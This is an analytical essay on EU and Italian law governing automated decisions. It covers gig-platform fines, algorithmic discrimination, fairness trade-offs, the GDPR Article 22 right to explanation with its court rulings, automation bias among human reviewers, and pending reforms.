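Deliveroo had about 8,000 riders in Italy. According to Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021), the company told inspectors that it used two criteria to decide who could book shifts first: whether riders were available on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings, and whether they turned up for booked shifts. The Garante fined Deliveroo 2.5 million euros. Hunton's *Italian Garante Fines Deliveroo 2.5M Euros for Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (2021) reports that the Garante faulted the company for not telling riders clearly how the algorithm managed their shifts, and for collecting a disproportionate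 amount of data. JD Supra (2021) notes that the authority ordered regular checks on the algorithms' results, as it had at Foodinho.

Nardocci welcomes both decisions but objects that the Garante treated discrimination and profiling as the same thing. Discrimination law distinguishes direct discrimination, where someone treats a person worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The Garante applied neither test. One reason may be that the GDPR has no article that simply forbids discriminatory profiling, only a recital under which organisations should prevent discriminatory effects. The EU's companion directive on police data does contain an outright ban on profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data, and Soro praised the Italian legislature in 2018 for backing it with criminal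 penalties.

On 31 December 2020, a court in Bologna applied the ordinary test to the same kind of booking system, in a case trade unions had brought against Deliveroo. The judge found indirect discrimination because the system treated riders who missed a shift to strike, or because they were ill, like those who missed it for no good reason. Deliveroo did make allowances for some absences, such as those caused by a fault in its own platform, so the judge concluded that it could take the reasons for an absence into account when it wanted to. The ruling is a useful correction to Soro's "blind determinism", since the company had chosen what its software would ignore.

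The authority inspected Foodinho again after the 2021 order. A rider, Sebastian Galassi, had died after a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022, and press reports that the company had disconnected his account prompted the inspection (Garante Privacy, 2024). Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports a second, larger fine over the data of more than 35,000 couriers, and says that several problematic practices had continued after the first. The EU has since adopted a directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires platforms to evaluate at least every two years how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment.

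### Is biased software easier to correct than biased people?

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the study of health software, thinks it is. In a 2019 article, he compared that study with an earlier one in which he and a colleague sent employers thousands of invented CVs and found that they favoured white-sounding names. Showing this took months, and the researchers then had no simple way to correct the employers' bias. For the health software, the researchers needed only records and statistics, and they worked with the manufacturer on a version that reduced the bias by 84%.

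This is a strong objection to Soro, who wrote much more about how software spreads prejudice than about how it could expose it. But the objection holds only if somebody with access to the records looks for the bias and has a reason to correct it. The Dutch government withheld SyRI's model from the court, and Foodinho had not carried out the checks itself. The objection is therefore an argument against banning such software, but also for making testing compulsory.

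Testers then have to decide what to measure, and reasonable measures can conflict. Suppose the million taxpayers in the earlier example belong to two groups of 500,000, with 1% evaders in the first group and 3% in the second. In both groups, the tool catches 80% of evaders and wrongly flags 5% of honest taxpayers. It flags 28,750 people in the first group, of whom 86% are honest, and 36,250 in the second, of whom 67% are honest. An honest person has the same chance of being flagged in either group, but a flagged person is much less likely to be an evader in the first.

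The agency could make flags equally reliable by using a different threshold for each group, but honest people in the two groups would then face different risks. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are unavoidable unless the groups have the same underlying rate or the predictions are perfect. Soro did not say which measure he preferred. His reference to a right not to be "wrongly profiled" suggests that he cared most about the risk to an honest person, though people in the first group could reasonably invoke that right too.

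### The data needed to find bias

The tax agency has to know which people are of immigrant origin to check whether its tool wrongly flags them more often. Yet the GDPR prohibits using data on ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and union membership, with limited exceptions. A company that complies by never collecting such data may discriminate for years without noticing.

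The AI Act of 2024 addressed this in Article 10(5), which allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They also have to restrict access to the sensitive data, avoid sharing it with other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

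This permission covered hiring software and credit scoring, which the Act classes as high-risk, but hardly helped with Soro's tax example. According to the Act's recitals, systems that tax authorities use for administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement tools. The permission also applied to those who develop a system rather than those who only use one, although a bank may be the only party that knows how its customers fared.

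In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to users of AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to widen it, but kept the strict necessity requirement. They also agreed to postpone the main duties for systems such as credit scoring and hiring software, including the duty to examine training data for bias, from August 2026 to December 2027.

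## What Soro read in Article 22: transparency, explanation and human intervention

Soro relied on Article 22 of the GDPR throughout, though he rarely discussed it for more than a sentence at a time. The article protects an individual against a particular decision, whereas testing software for bias protects people as members of a group.

### The article, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that the paragraph is a prohibition, so companies must comply even if nobody invokes the right.

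A decision has legal effects if, for example, it ends a person's benefits. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. Recital 71, in the Regulation's preamble, gives as examples the automatic refusal of online credit and online recruitment without human involvement. Most targeted advertising falls below the threshold, according to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018.

Paragraph 2 lets software decide alone in three situations: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Spiller (2021), in *Il diritto di comprendere, il dovere di spiegare*, objects that these exceptions are broad enough to become the rule. This is a danger with loans, because a bank can say that automation is necessary to handle the number of applications, or add a consent box to the form. The guidelines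 are meant to limit the first argument by treating automation as unnecessary if a less intrusive method would work.

Under paragraph 3, a company that relies on contract or consent must give the person "at least" the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must set its own safeguards. Paragraph 4 largely keeps sensitive data, such as health records, out of these decisions.

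The transparency duties are in Articles 13 to 15, not Article 22. They require a company to disclose that it makes automated decisions and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the company obtains the data, before it makes any decision. Article 15 applies when a person asks, which may be after a refusal.

### What Soro made of it

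Soro already called for a human filter, alongside transparency and the right to contest, in the anniversary speech of October 2017 (Soro 2017, in *Persona, diritti fondamentali, innovazione*). In July 2018 Soro softened that demand to a filter "at least in the last instance", but dropped the qualification when speaking in May 2019. By 2021 Soro was writing that the GDPR and its companion directive on police data had established a "right to explanation" and a right to human review.

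Soro's 2018 version is the closest to the text of Article 22. When a bank relies on contract or consent, the article lets a refused applicant demand human review afterwards, but doesn't require an employee to look at every refusal. Soro used the word "almeno" ("at least") about timing, while in the Italian text of the article, which the Comune di Como reproduces, it introduces the list of minimum safeguards.

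Elsewhere Soro went well beyond the wording of Article 22. In his 2019 speech he talked about freeing "decisions about people" from machine determinism, without limiting this to decisions that software makes alone or that have serious effects. In June 2020 he said that only a fair combination of technology and the "human factor" could make tax profiling fully legitimate, though a tool that only suggests files for an inspector to open probably doesn't make a decision under Article 22. He also said that search engines must not leave choices affecting fundamental rights to a computer procedure alone, and gave the example of a person's acquittal appearing below older links about the charges. This is a good example of harm, but calling a search ranking a "decision" would take some argument.

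Soro seems to have read Article 22 as an instance of a general principle that somebody must be accountable for what software does to a person. The principle is defensible, but a taxpayer would often need a different article to enforce it in court.

### What the applicant needs to know

The woman whose bank refused her a loan online could receive two different kinds of information. The bank provides transparency if its website states that software decides on applications, that it scores income, debts, length of residence and missed payments, and that it rejects anyone who scores below 600. This information is the same for every customer, and she could have read it before applying.

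From an explanation, she would learn that she scored 585 and that two missed payments had each lowered her score by 20 points. She could then check her statements and find that she had made one of those payments on time. Correcting the error would raise her score to 605, enough to qualify under the bank's rule. She knew from the general notice that missed payments mattered, but it gave her no reason to suspect that the bank had recorded one wrongly.

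If a program derived the scoring rule from past loans, there may be no table of points to show her. The bank can still change one item in her application, run the software again and report whether the answer changes. Computer scientists call the result a counterfactual explanation. There are usually several true explanations, so the bank might tell her that another 200 euros of monthly income would have been enough, and she would never learn about the payment.

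Explanations can also help customers manipulate their scores, a risk Soro mentioned to the bankers in 2018 in *Fintech, protezione dati personali e blockchain*. He complained that algorithms make it harder for customers to understand why a company makes them a particular offer. But he also expected customers to improve their scores artificially, by hiring firms that manage online reputations or by tampering with the data about themselves. The risk depends on what the bank measures. Online behaviour is much easier to fake than two years of repayments, which is perhaps a reason not to base scores on it.

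### Does the GDPR grant a right to an explanation?

When Soro wrote of a "right to explanation" in 2021, lawyers had been arguing for about five years over whether it existed. Recital 71 lists it among the safeguards, but Article 22 leaves it out.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in a 2017 paper that the law gives people no right to learn why a system reached a particular decision, though they accepted that people could learn how it works in general. They reasoned that a recital helps to interpret a law but can't create a right that the law lacks. The omission also looked deliberate to them, because the European Parliament had proposed putting an explanation in the article and the final text did not include it. De Felice (2020), in *Processi decisionali algoritmici ed AI*, gives the gap between recital and article as a reason to deny the right, and Stringhi (2021),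 in *Intelligenza giustizia artificiale*, lists the missing right among the article's limits.

The best reply starts from the right to contest, which Article 22 includes. Sarra (2019), in *Il diritto di contestazione delle decisioni automatizzate nel Regolamento Europeo*, argues that this right seems to presuppose an explanation, and that how much must be explained depends on what the person needs to make the challenge. The loan example supports this, since the applicant had nothing to contest until she knew about the payment. Messinetti (2021), in *La vulnerabilità della persona digitale*, also finds a right to an explanation in Article 22, reading it together with the values of the surrounding legal system. Spiller is more cautious, noting that the authorities' guidelines stopped short of a full right to an explanation and that disclosure can conflict with intellectual property.

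The EU Court of Justice settled most of this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court had already held that the agency owed her more information, but the authority responsible for enforcing that judgment decided that the agency had done enough.

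The judges held that Article 15 requires the agency to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must submit the material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot exclude all trade secrets from access in advance.

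Soro was therefore correct that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, though his opponents were correct that the wording of Article 22 does not include one. The Court derived it from the right of access, partly for the reason Sarra had given, that people need an explanation to contest a decision effectively. A company therefore has to give the explanation only to people who ask for it, which is a practical drawback.

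### The teachers' algorithm

Italy's administrative courts had already reached the same position on public bodies. When some teachers complained that the education ministry's software had assigned them to schools in distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted, nobody could tell them why.

The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of them in April 2019 (judgment 2270). It welcomed automation for large, standardised procedures, but treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form. The administration must therefore disclose who designed the algorithm, which data it uses and how it sets priorities. It must also translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens can understand that rule and judges can review it.

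In December 2019 (judgments 8472 to 8474) the court drew three requirements from European law, including the GDPR. A person must be able to know that an algorithm is being used to decide and understand its logic. A human must be able to check the decision and confirm or overturn it. The administration must prevent discrimination by correcting inaccurate data and reducing the risk of error. These requirements are close to what Soro had told parliament in 2018. The judges went further than he did on secrecy, holding that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. Dun & Bradstreet, as a private agency, can at least ask for a balancing of interests.

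The judgments also weaken an excuse that authorities might make for machine learning, that nobody can explain the algorithm. An office that must translate its algorithm into a legal rule takes a risk if it buys one that nobody can translate. But people had written the sorting procedure in the teachers' software, so the court did not have to decide how good a translation must be when the rule has thousands of learned parameters.

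### When software decides "solely"

Under the guidelines, having an employee approve each result takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision. A company might also try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work with another company, which the Court of Justice addressed in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023.

A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and SCHUFA would not reveal how it had weighted her data. It argued that it only supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision. If that were correct, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either one, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA had no decision to explain.

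The judges closed the gap by treating the score itself as the automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. Fasano, writing about the judgment, warns that the law's protection may disappear if it depends on working out, for each combination of data, software and staff, whether the person or the machine determined the outcome.

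The ruling doesn't fully remove that difficulty. A bank that follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 clearly draws strongly on it, but it's less clear whether a bank that follows it in 70 does. We may not learn much from the figure alone, since a careful employee will also agree with a good score most of the time. Finding out what the employee does when the score is wrong would be more informative.

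### Reviewers who agree with the machine

In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this by having 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

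Hiring experiments support the same conclusion. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the AI favoured one group, they followed its advice up to 90% of the time. In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported on an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

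This is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. Palmerini (2023), in *Decisioni algoritmiche e diritto dei dati*, rightly treats it as part of the question of what counts as a wholly automated decision. A reviewer who has full authority to overrule the software but hardly ever recognises its mistakes meets the formal requirement without providing the protection it was meant to give.

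Reviewers don't always defer, though. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault had made the software show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. They had also heard what the caller said, which was information the software lacked, whereas the radiologists had only the same image as the software.

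That difference is encouraging for Soro's filter "in the last instance". A person who contests a decision can supply something new, such as the bank statement showing that she paid on time, whereas an employee who approves refusals all day sees only the data the software used. But few people may complain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank wrongly refuses 500 applicants a year. If 10% of them contest and a careful reviewer corrects 80% of those cases, 40 people get their loans. A bored clerk who glances at every refusal and catches one mistake in ten would help 50. Soro's filter needs reviewers who are easy to reach as well as competent, and he said little about either requirement.

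### Vita's objection

Vincenzo Vita thought rules like these would come too late. Reviewing the Garante's report in June 2017, he called it "beautiful and impossible" because he largely agreed with it but expected the legal toolkit, which had been advanced for its time, to be ineffective. He recalled that Stefano Rodotà, the Garante's first president, had warned from the start about relying on rules alone. Vita saw the big internet companies as the real masters, and wanted to make them pay taxes and reveal "the magic formula" of their algorithms.

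Later events have supported his objection on timing, since the GDPR had applied for almost seven years before the Court of Justice confirmed that people could get an explanation. His objection is even stronger on scope, because the power he feared lies mainly in tracking people and steering what they see, and much of that falls below the threshold of Article 22.

Soro had already conceded part of this. In *Big data e privacy*, Soro (2017) said that good regulation was essential but not sufficient, and that the public needed a new awareness. In the speech that Vita reviewed, he admitted that the law struggles to keep pace, but noted that the new Regulation shifts protection from remedy to prevention by making companies build safeguards into their systems from the start. Probably his best answer came that October, when he said that the law risks becoming subordinate to whatever is new simply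 by giving up trying to regulate it. Vita can hardly disagree, since forcing companies to reveal their algorithms and pay their taxes also takes laws. The objection still holds in part, because Article 22 is a remedy and mostly helps people after software has decided against them.

### Changes in Brussels and Rome

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as an attempt to cut the cost of complying with EU digital rules. The new text would replace the right in paragraph 1 with a list of when software may decide alone. It would also allow a company to call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then automate its refusals without showing that it needed to, though applicants would keep their right to human review.

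Member states resisted the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that these changes appeared to have been dropped from the governments' draft compromise. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). EDRi's finding concerns the earlier draft, so it doesn't establish what the October position says about the article. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with Parliament and the Commission were still to come. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. As of early December 2026, the existing Article 22 is still in force.

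The right to an explanation could also shrink without any change to Article 22. The Commission's proposal would let companies refuse access requests that people "abuse" for purposes other than protecting their data. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports on a study in which the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the package would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. Since *Dun & Bradstreet* bases the right to an explanation on the right of access, a company might use this ground to refuse a worker who wants an explanation for an employment claim.

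Italy has since moved closer to Soro's position. Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, reserves some decisions for people. Only judges may interpret the law, assess facts and evidence, and issue rulings. In public administration, AI may only support the official, who remains solely responsible for the decision. In health care, medical professionals must always make the decision. The hypothetical acne scheme, in which software prescribes and doctors later check a sample, would probably be unlawful in Italy once doctors stopped approving each prescription.

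These provisions cover courts and hospitals, two of the settings that worried Soro most. They require more than Article 22 does because the patient or defendant doesn't have to request human intervention. They don't give loan applicants a similar guarantee against private banks. They also include no guidance on how a judge or doctor can avoid simply agreeing with the software, and an official who is solely responsible for a decision may find it safer to follow the score than to explain later why she ignored it.
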